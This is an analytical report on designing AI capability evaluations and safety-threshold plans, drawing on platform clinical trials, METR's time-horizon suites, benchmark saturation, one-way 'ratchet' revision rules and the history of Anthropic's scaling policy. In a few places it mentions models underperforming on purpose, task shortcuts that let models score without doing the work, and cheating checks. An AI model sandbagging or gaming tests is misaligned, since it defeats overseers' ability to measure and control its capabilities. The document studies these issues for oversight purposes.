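STAMPEDE, a British-led trial in advanced prostate cancer, began in 2005 with six groups. One received standard hormone therapy alone, and the other five also received docetaxel, zoledronic acid, celecoxib or a pair of these drugs. A treatment had to show enough promise at each of three interim analyses to continue. These analyses used failure-free survival, the time until the cancer got worse or killed the patient, because waiting for enough deaths to analyse would have taken years longer.

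| Look | Outcome | Hazard ratio needed | Chance that a useless drug passes this look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | Below 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | Below 0.92 | 25% |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | Below 0.89 | 10% |
| Final | Overall survival | Statistically significant benefit | 2.5% |

The hazard ratio is the rate of events in the treatment group divided by the rate in the control group, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. A drug that cut the rate by a quarter had a 95% chance of passing each early look.

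At the second look, celecoxib's ratio was 0.94, and in 2011 STAMPEDE stopped recruiting to both celecoxib groups. The result was still compatible with a modest benefit, but the investigators accepted the risk of losing it because they could offer later patients something more promising. The trial added abiraterone the same year and, in a comparison of 1,917 men, the drug cut the death rate by 37%. Docetaxel, one of the original drugs, passed every look and raised median survival from 71 to 81 months. Nearly 12,000 men had joined by the time recruitment ended in 2023.

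The early looks work because a drug that doesn't delay the cancer is unlikely to prolong life. An evaluation plan can similarly start with cheap automated tests. If a model can't do the basic steps of an attack, evaluators can skip the expensive study with novices.

#### RECOVERY

The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the team drafted the protocol. The team added hydroxychloroquine six days later, and azithromycin and tocilizumab in April.

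| Treatment | Patients on it | Patients on usual care | Deaths within 28 days: treatment | Deaths within 28 days: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 4,321 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 3,155 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Lopinavir-ritonavir | 1,616 | 3,424 | 23% | 22% |
| Azithromycin | 2,582 | 5,181 | 22% | 22% |
| Tocilizumab | 2,022 | 2,094 | 31% | 35% |

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped the sickest patients most. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. The steering committee had closed the dexamethasone group on 8 June without seeing its results, because it judged that 2,000 patients were enough. The investigators announced the results eight days later, less than three months after the first patient enrolled.

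RECOVERY could add treatments quickly because almost everything else stayed fixed. Every treatment had the same main outcome, and hospital staff filled in the same short forms whichever drugs they had in stock.

### A shared control group

Four separate two-arm trials with 1,000 patients in each arm need 8,000 patients. If the four treatments share one control group of 1,000, the total falls to 5,000. In an evaluation plan, the reference models are the shared control. The institute runs them once on a new harness and compares every new model that it tests in the same way with those runs.

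Control patients have to join during the same period as the patients they are compared with. Suppose a useless drug had joined RECOVERY once dexamethasone was part of usual care, and researchers had compared its patients with the 4,321 earlier controls. Deaths would have appeared to fall from 25.7% to about 22.9%, and the drug would have got the credit for dexamethasone's effect. Both trials avoided this by comparing each treatment only with control patients who joined while it was available and could have received it.

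Using a model's stored score as a baseline is like using control patients from earlier in a trial. METR (2026) moved its software tasks from one evaluation platform to another and ran five models on both. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's 50% time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this variation was due to chance, but GPT-4o and one other model did significantly worse on the new platform. Anyone comparing a new model with GPT-4o should therefore run both on the same platform.

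Studies with people can also use an older model as the control. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups did the same task and their members differed only by chance, the older model gives a fair baseline, which stored results from last year's participants would not.

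#### Does a trial of many drugs need a correction?

Suppose five useless drugs share a control group, all groups are the same size, and each drug has a 2.5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is about 9%, compared with 12% for five separate trials. Sharing a control group lowers the chance because false positives then tend to occur together. If the control patients happen to do badly, several useless drugs look good at once.

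Some statisticians want a stricter test for each drug to keep the total chance of a false positive at 2.5%. Others reply that each comparison addresses a separate question, that nobody corrects across separate trials, and that a correction would penalise the more efficient design. This reply is convincing for unrelated drugs but weak for several doses of one drug, where the company needs only one lucky result.

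An evaluation plan needs no such correction if a model must pass every test. But the chance of a false clearance grows with the number of models tested. If a developer submits three threshold models in a year and each has a 3.8% chance of being falsely cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared is 11%. A fault in the test suite could also lead to all three being cleared.

The FDA finalised its guidance on master protocols for cancer drugs in March 2022. In December 2023 it issued draft guidance for drugs in general, which recommends comparing patients on a drug with control patients who enrolled during the same period. This guidance is probably still a draft, though sponsors can run platform trials without it.

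### How METR's software tasks ran out

METR revised its suite in January 2026 because the suite had too few tasks that were hard for the latest models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Many of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or shortcuts that let a model score without doing the work.

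The revision changed the estimates for older models as well:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

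Estimates fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones, which made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour (180-minute) threshold on the old suite and above it on the new one. If the plan had instead required the upper end of the 95% interval to be below three hours, GPT-5 would not have been cleared on either suite, because the upper end was 281 minutes on the old suite and 480 minutes on the new one.

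METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, because some of the others were no longer available and some very old ones needed a different harness. It ran two models on the new tasks just before their developers withdrew them. A plan that relies on reference models should require developers to keep them available to the institute.

#### Opus 4.6 and after

The larger suite was adequate for only a few weeks. According to Aigazine, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the corrected estimate at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the tasks, and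 METR needs failures on long tasks to estimate the limit of a model's ability.

According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results from an extended suite on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For more than six months in between, METR had no reliable horizon for the strongest models.

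The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models design an AI evaluation and METR's staff score it. The staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models had been clearly below it a year earlier. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, on tasks with checkable answers, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most human times in the new suite are estimates and that it has few judgement tasks.

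Estimated times matter a great deal if a plan sets its threshold in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 12 hours could really be at five hours or at 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the suite is better for measuring how fast models improve than for determining whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

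### The survey of 16 staff

Under Anthropic's policy in February 2026, a model reached the AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold, so they no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold.

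Anthropic disclosed that its tests no longer worked. It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. Critics accepted that the tests no longer worked but objected to their replacement, because outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's opinion survey of its own employees.

The respondents may not judge independently, which is a bigger weakness than their small number. Suppose a model is at the threshold and each of the 16 researchers has a 20% chance of recognising it. The chance that all of them miss it is only 2.8% if they judge independently, but 80% if they all rely on the same shared impression. Colleagues who use the same model for similar work and discuss it with each other are probably closer to the second case. They also work for the company that wants to release the model.

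A survey could still be useful evidence if, before anyone had used the new model, the parties agreed on the question, the respondents and the number of yes answers that would block clearance. Some respondents should come from outside the company. Every respondent should answer the same question about an older model, as a control. If some answers are unclear, the interviewer should go back to every respondent, not only those who said yes.

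Independent evaluators now rely on similar evidence. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence came from one task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. This is better than a company surveying itself, because METR drew the conclusion. But Anthropic supplied much of the information and could review and edit the summaries of both evaluations before METR approved them.

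### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified with the original SWE-bench team in August 2024. The benchmark consists of 500 real software faults that human developers had checked. OpenAI used it in its safety framework to track how well models could work on their own. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

By then the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty, for example because the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score a fair attempt could reach. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original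 fixes from memory.

In a safety test, memorised answers would raise a model's score and make clearance harder to get, while broken tasks would lower it and could lead to false clearance. Because of broken tasks, a plan also can't define saturation as a score near 100%. METR (2026) gives a more extreme case. If 2% of a suite's tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's horizon at 99% reliability would come out as zero.

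OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but later found many broken tasks in it too. A replacement chosen in a hurry can have the same faults as the original test.

### Entry and exit rules for a standing suite

The newest models always score too high on a saturated test to be cleared by it, so a developer has a reason to call the test outdated. Sometimes the developer is right, as with Anthropic's automated tests, which were easier than a researcher's job, so a high score didn't show that a model could do the job. In the 200-task plan, by contrast, a model that solves 150 tasks has crossed the threshold, and a harder set of tasks wouldn't change that.

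For tests that are easier than the danger they stand for, the parties could agree on these rules:

1. The institute starts to build a successor as soon as any company's model reaches a trigger score, which the parties set when the old test enters the plan.
2. A new test enters once people with the relevant skills have shown that its tasks are solvable, and once the institute has set the cut-off without seeing scores from a model that is awaiting clearance.
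3. Evaluators then run both tests for at least six months and at least two new models, with the same reference models on each. A new model has to pass both.
4. The old test leaves the plan between two models' evaluations, never during one.
5. If no successor is ready, a model that scores too high on the old test does not get clearance, and the developer applies the stricter safeguards.

#### Setting the trigger

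The trigger has to allow for the time it takes to build a test. METR was already working on longer tasks in January 2026 and published results from them almost ten months later. If horizons double every four months, they grow almost sixfold in that time, so the trigger for a suite that works up to 16 hours should be about 2.8 hours.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed that point in November 2025, and METR's warning came less than six months later, because progress was faster than the trend. A trigger of 90 minutes would have given almost 13 months' notice, because o3 passed it in April 2025. The parties should therefore set the trigger lower than the trend suggests.

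Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A model can cross that range quickly, so a trigger inside it gives less warning than the number of doublings suggests.

#### Overlap and exit

The overlap is possible only if the new test is introduced while some models can still pass the old one. Otherwise every new model fails the old test, so none can meet the requirement to pass both. The CORE-Bench team did this in the right order, with a reserve test set ready before its benchmark was saturated.

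During the overlap, the institute should change one thing at a time. METR replaced its tasks and platform together, but it also ran some models on the old tasks with both platforms. It could therefore tell that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and chance, not the platform.

A retired test can still help check elicitation. If a new model does badly on tasks its predecessors solved easily, the harness may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Either would cast doubt on its low scores on the harder tests.

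#### When there is no successor

Rule 5 will sometimes put strict safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and developers will object to being punished for the institute's delay. With a new model every four months, a gap as long as METR's would affect one or two models. But without the rule, developers would gain from the delay and have little reason to help with a harder test. The rule also prevents a late switch to weaker evidence. A staff survey could replace the missing test only if the plan had named it in advance and set a cut-off for it.

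### What harder tests cost

Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, which can cost about a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. This is one reason METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks by January 2026.

Testing fewer people may not save money. Suppose the institute builds 60 research tasks of 32 hours each to find out whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher. Researchers at that level attempt each task once and complete 60% of them, so the institute sets the threshold at 60%. It clears a model that completes 29 or fewer tasks, so a model with a true completion rate of 60% has a 4.4% chance of being cleared.

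But 60 human attempts give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 48% to 72%. If such researchers really complete 50% of these tasks, a model exactly as good as they are gets clearance 45% of the time. With four attempts per task, the interval narrows to 54% to 66%. At $300 an hour, that raises the cost of the human attempts from about $580,000 to $2.3 million. A cheaper option is to use the lower end of the first interval, 48%, as the threshold, but this withholds clearance from more safe models.

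Running the tests is comparatively cheap, but it takes time. METR has the model attempt each task six times and says that evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because of restarts and checks for cheating.

### Will fixed tests soon bound nothing?

Some evaluators expect that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no test written in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in a frontier model. Each new test has to be harder than the last, so it costs more and takes longer to build. Meanwhile, models are improving so fast that a test could be saturated before it is finished.

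METR's experience in 2026 supports much of this argument. Within about three months, the revised suite could no longer measure the newest models. The November suite extended the range again, but most of its human times were estimates. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year.

Tests of judgement have lasted better so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Such tests are a reasonable way to show that a model can't yet replace a researcher. They provide little evidence about other hazards, since a model that writes a poor research report may still be an excellent hacker. They also need expert graders, and METR's ratings rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in only a year.

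Evaluators can avoid fixed tasks by giving several models the same batch of unsolved problems on the same day. The answers can't be in the training data, and the older models act as the control. Each problem can be used only once, because its published solution may end up in the next model's training data. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 doesn't need unsolved problems, but it measures only the gain over an older model. If three successive models each make people 1.8 times as fast as the model before, people end up almost six times as fast, so evaluators would have to keep the original baseline model in the comparison to measure the total gain.

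No method can justify a bound that is no longer true. Once a model has a dangerous ability, an accurate test will detect it, and the developer needs safeguards rather than a harder test. If the pessimists are right about 2027, most cases will fall under rule 5, and the parties should spend as much effort agreeing on the stricter safeguards as on the next set of tasks.

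## Allowing only stricter revisions

A *ratchet rule* lets the parties revise an agreed plan at any time and for any reason, provided that the new plan is stricter than the old one. Nobody has to check who has seen which results, because a stricter revision can't help a dangerous model get clearance. The rule also forbids the parties from retiring a saturated test, since that test could have blocked a model.

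### What the rule guarantees

A revision is stricter if every set of results that clears a model under the new plan would also have cleared it under the old one. Let A be the collection of all results that lead to clearance under the old plan, and B the same collection for the new plan. The rule requires B to lie entirely inside A. The chance that a model's results fall in B therefore can't exceed the chance that they fall in A:

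P(B) ≤ P(A).

This holds for every model. For a model at or above the threshold, the two probabilities are its chances of being falsely cleared under the new and old plans.

The parties can even choose the revision after seeing the results. Suppose the institute looks at the score and then picks one of several stricter plans. Whichever it picks, the model gets clearance only if its results lie in A, so the overall chance of clearance is still at most P(A). The same argument covers any number of further revisions.

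In the 200-task plan, a single test with a cut-off of 87 has a 3.8% chance of clearing a threshold model. If the institute may lower the cut-off to 83 whenever it likes, the chance stays between 1.0% and 3.8%. If the developer could raise it to 90 whenever the score made that useful, the chance would be 9.0%. Non-binding futility rules follow the same logic, since an extra reason to stop can only reduce the chance of clearance.

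Allowing only stricter revisions guarantees that the new plan is no more likely than the old one to clear a model, but the old plan may already clear too many. If an outdated harness lowers the success rate of a model at the threshold by five points, the old plan clears that model 36% of the time, and the new plan could do so just as often. The evaluators also have to keep running the old test in the old way, because the proof compares the old and new decision rules on the same results.

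### Where a ratchet goes wrong

#### Replacing a test

Suppose a model fails the 200 tasks, and the parties replace them with 200 new ones of the same difficulty and keep the same cut-off. Neither test is stricter, because a model can pass either one and fail the other. If the developer can count the better result, a threshold model has a 7.5% chance of clearance.

Under a ratchet, new tasks can be added to the old ones but can't replace them. A model at the threshold then has about a 0.15% chance of passing both tests. But a model that can solve 40% of the tasks, well below the threshold, fails at least one test 26% of the time, up from 14% with a single test. Once the old test is saturated, no new model can pass both. The exit rules for removing tests from a standing suite would therefore violate a strict ratchet.

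#### Removing a faulty test

Whether a ratchet permits a repair depends on whether the fault made the evaluation too lenient or too strict. Suppose 12 of the 200 tasks are impossible because of broken software. With the cut-off at 87, a threshold model then has a 17% chance of being cleared. Removing the 12 tasks and lowering the cut-off to 82 would make the evaluation stricter, so the parties can make these changes.

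Now suppose that the 12 tasks leak their answers and every model solves them. The model that can solve 40% of ordinary tasks then fails 48% of the time. The parties again want to remove the tasks and use a cut-off of 82 for the other 188, which would bring the model's failure rate back to 14%. A threshold model would have a 4.7% chance of clearance, within the agreed 5%. But the leak had reduced that chance to 0.3%, so a ratchet would block the change even though it would only return the error rate to the agreed level.

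#### Keeping every added test

If the parties add a test with each new model, three times a year, they have ten tests after three years. If a safe model passes each test 86% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of clearance falls as follows:

| Tests in the plan | Chance that the model passes them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 22% |

Some of the ten tests may cover hazards that later turned out to be unimportant, but they go on blocking models.

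#### Agreeing to less at the start

Suppose the institute proposes a cut-off of 87, and the developer isn't sure that the tasks measure hacking ability fairly. It would accept 87 for a year, but if the number can only go down, it insists on 90. With a cut-off of 90, the chance that at least one of three threshold models gets clearance is about a quarter, compared with 11% at 87. The ratchet prevents the plan from becoming looser later, but the developer's expectation of it has led to a looser cut-off at the start.

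### One-way rules in other fields

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it discharges, and the permit lasts up to five years. Since 1987, an *anti-backsliding* rule has generally barred regulators from setting looser limits when they renew it. The main exceptions are that:

- the plant has changed substantially
- new information would have justified a looser limit at the start
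- the regulator made a technical or legal mistake, for some kinds of permit
- events outside the permit holder's control leave no reasonable remedy
- the permit holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still couldn't meet the limit.

Even then, the new limit can't be looser than current national guidelines for the industry or cause a breach of water quality standards. Revised test methods don't count as new information, so a polluter can't get a looser limit just because the regulator now measures pollution differently. An evaluation plan could copy the exception for mistakes, which would let the parties remove the leaked tasks.

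American energy efficiency law has a similar rule. The Department of Energy may not weaken a standard for appliances, and in 2004 a federal appeals court stopped it from replacing a published standard for air conditioners with a lower one. The law also covers changes to the test. If a new procedure alters the measured efficiency, the department tests a sample of products that only just meet the old standard, and their average under the new procedure becomes the new standard. This is a bridging study that uses products at the threshold as the reference. It lets the number move in either direction while the standard stays equally strict, whereas a rule that only allowed stricter numbers would not.

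Clinical trials show that a rule allowing only changes that seem stricter can still make a test easier to pass. Many designs let a sponsor enlarge a trial after an interim look but not shrink it, which seems stricter because it adds data. Chen, DeMets and Lan showed in 2004 that a sponsor can safely do this with an ordinary final test if the interim result is promising, meaning that the trial would have at least a 50% chance of success at its planned size if the trend continued. In that case the extra data tends to dilute a lucky start, but after a weak start it gives a useless drug another chance to pass.

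The same happens in the 200-task plan if a developer whose model fails may add 200 tasks and have the model judged by the usual 5% cut-off for 400 tasks, which is 183. A threshold model's overall chance of clearance then rises from 3.8% to about 7%. The larger test is more precise, but it clears some models that the original test failed.

### The argument over rigid commitments in AI

Few people have proposed or criticised rules that allow only stricter revisions to AI evaluation plans specifically. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, makes the closest criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid commitment is risky when nobody knows enough to write a good one, and that it can force a company into very burdensome actions that reduce risk only a little. He prefers ambitious but achievable targets.

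His account also shows how parties agree to less at the start. Anthropic wanted outside experts to review its risk assessments, but committed to this only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky thinks an earlier trigger would have been better, but he accepted the late one partly because it made the company less likely to regret the commitment if it couldn't find a suitable reviewer.

Karnofsky raises another problem that the proof does not cover. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years models would cross thresholds at which the old policy was understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide this protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar extent. Staff would have been under constant pressure to argue that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards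 were good enough. A ratchet stops a developer from loosening the text of a plan, but the developer can still interpret the text more loosely, and the pressure to do so grows as the text becomes harder to meet.

Anthropic's current policy contains some soft ratchets. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time", but it can still change the details. It also says it will strive not to weaken its published safety goals simply because it can't achieve them. The Clean Water Act, by contrast, lets regulators loosen a permit's limits when the permit holder has tried and failed to meet them, but only if the holder shows that it installed and ran the required equipment.

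### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 3.4

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, so the policy is a good test of the idea. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. A similar definition works here, although a policy covers more than an evaluation plan. A change is stricter if it only takes options away from the company, looser if it only adds them, and not comparable if it does both. The table sorts the main changes by this definition, using Anthropic's stated reasons.

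| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An affirmative case replaces prespecified evaluations | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve in advance | Not comparable |
| 2.0 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, up from three | Frequent rounds left too little time for better testing | Looser |
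| 2.0 | No fixed sixfold scaling buffer between a tested model and a threshold | The science can't support a precise buffer | Looser |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify when models need more than the current safeguards | Stricter |
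| 2.1 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | The main threats don't depend on theft by a few employees | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied commitment to pause | If one company pauses, less careful rivals set the pace | Looser |
| 3.0 | Regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals | More transparency and accountability | Stricter |
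| 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust can demand outside review of risk reports | None given | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat more closely | Not comparable |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only some staff, at least 200, must see unredacted risk reports | Some information is too sensitive to share with all regular staff | Looser |
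| 3.4 | The company must disclose when it redacts a public report | None given; it already did so | Stricter |

#### The end of prespecified evaluations

In 2023, a preset test could hold back an Anthropic model even if staff had come to think the test was poor. The affirmative case that replaced these tests put a heavier burden of proof on Anthropic but let it choose the evidence, so neither version is stricter than the other. A rule allowing only stricter revisions would have required both the tests and the affirmative case, and Anthropic would have had to keep tests it considered outdated.

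In the same update, the company relaxed two requirements it had just missed. One was the three-month interval, which it had overrun by three days to improve its elicitation. The other was the sixfold buffer, which its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish. Its reasons are credible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is a correction or an excuse.

GovAI points out another loosening that Anthropic left out of its changelog. The first policy let the company relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

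#### The security standard of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that attackers who wanted help with a weapon were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model.

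That may be right, but eight days later the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it before it had a model to apply the standard to.

#### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved protection against theft by states to the industry list. Anthropic gave three reasons: its test results were ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It said it could have defined those requirements so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent.

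The company did not lower any safeguards already in place, as GovAI notes, but it gave up promises about safeguards it had not built.

#### Rewording the automated research threshold

Anthropic has changed this threshold more often than any other:

- *October 2024:* one threshold, for AI that can either do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress.
- *March 2025:* a separate threshold for each of these abilities, with dramatic acceleration as the higher one.
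- *February 2026:* only the higher one, defined as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
- *April 2026:* the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.
- *July 2026:* the threshold does not count cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI.

The 2025 split kept both triggers and added detail on the safeguards for each. Dropping the entry-level threshold in 2026 loosened the policy. The February text can be read in two ways, and the April change was looser than one reading and equivalent to the other. Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard, and doubling researchers' productivity may not meet it. If the effective scale of AI systems normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold in a year.

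The July change was looser too. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without those tools, but the overall rate is unchanged, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect when progress starts to speed up further progress, and that this has proved hard to define.

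The July wording took effect one week before the date covered by the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just under the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. With a result this close, small changes in wording can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed. A ratchet would have kept the earlier wordings in force, so Anthropic would have had to assess its models against those as well.

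The looser wording did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited until it observed a doubling. But Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

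### GovAI's verdict and the critics' case

GovAI's two authors first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would break or would escape by arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

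The critics' main complaint is that people relied on the old promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that you have not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another commenter says that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replies that he always expected major changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what.

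The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks that Anthropic broke promises, but gives it credit for saying so before it had to choose between a pause and a release. He adds that hardly anyone wants the company to keep the old policy just because it promised to. Habryka, whom he quotes, calls the old policy unworkable. The two sides therefore agree more about the revision itself than they seem to, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should face consequences for having made the promise and whether anyone should trust its next one.

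thezvi promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is too early to tell how long the pause will last or what it will cost. But Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its commitment to do so, which suggests that a company's written commitments are a poor guide to how cautious it will be.

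### Softer versions

A strict ratchet would have blocked the looser changes to Anthropic's policy, including some that probably improved its testing. The parties to an evaluation plan could instead allow loosening under conditions:

| Rule | The 12 leaked tasks | The security change of May 2025 | The threshold change of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ratchet | The parties keep them | Blocked | The old wording stays in force too |
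| Outside approval | The institute can approve their removal | A reviewer decides before Claude Opus 4 comes out | A reviewer decides before the August risk report |
| Six-month delay | They stay for six months | No effect until November 2025 | No effect until January 2027 |
| Future models only | They stay for the current model | Claude Opus 4 needs the old standard | The July models face the old wording |

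*Outside approval* is the only one of the three softer rules that requires someone to judge whether a change is justified, so a faulty test can be fixed quickly. It depends on a reviewer who is competent and willing to refuse.

*A delay* before loosening a rule gives critics time to respond and makes it harder to loosen the rule for a model that is nearly ready. The delay should be longer than the usual gap of about four months between models, or a developer may hold a model back until the new rule applies. Karnofsky considered the 2026 rewrite urgent and wished it had come sooner, because staff were working under the old requirements every day. A delay would keep staff under old requirements for longer, but that is much easier to bear than a permanent ban on loosening them.

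*Limiting a change to future models* prevents the developer from changing the rule to pass a model that has just failed. The developer still has a motive to loosen the rule, because the next model will probably be stronger and have even more trouble passing. Suppose the parties raise the cut-off by three tasks for each new model, from 87 to 90, 93 and 96. Each step looks small, but the chance of false clearance rises from 3.8% to 9%, 18% and 31%.

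Requiring only a public explanation is weaker still, though it has some effect. Karnofsky describes colleagues who hesitated to change a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the earlier wording of each safety goal that the company completes or meaningfully changes, so readers can compare the versions.

For a test with a numerical cut-off, the best choice is probably to combine outside approval with a fixed ceiling on the chance of false clearance. The parties may loosen the plan for future models if the institute agrees and that chance stays at or below the original 5%. They can remove the leaked tasks, which brings the chance to 4.7%, but can't raise the cut-off to 90. If the fault is found during a test, they use the blinded procedure for scoring corrections.

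A threshold stated in words has no error rate to cap. When the parties reword one, the developer could report whether each of its next two models meets the threshold under the old wording and under the new. If the two answers differ for either model, the new wording has changed a decision, and the institute could require the stricter safeguards until it has reviewed the reason for the change.

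## What AI law and company policies require when a plan changes

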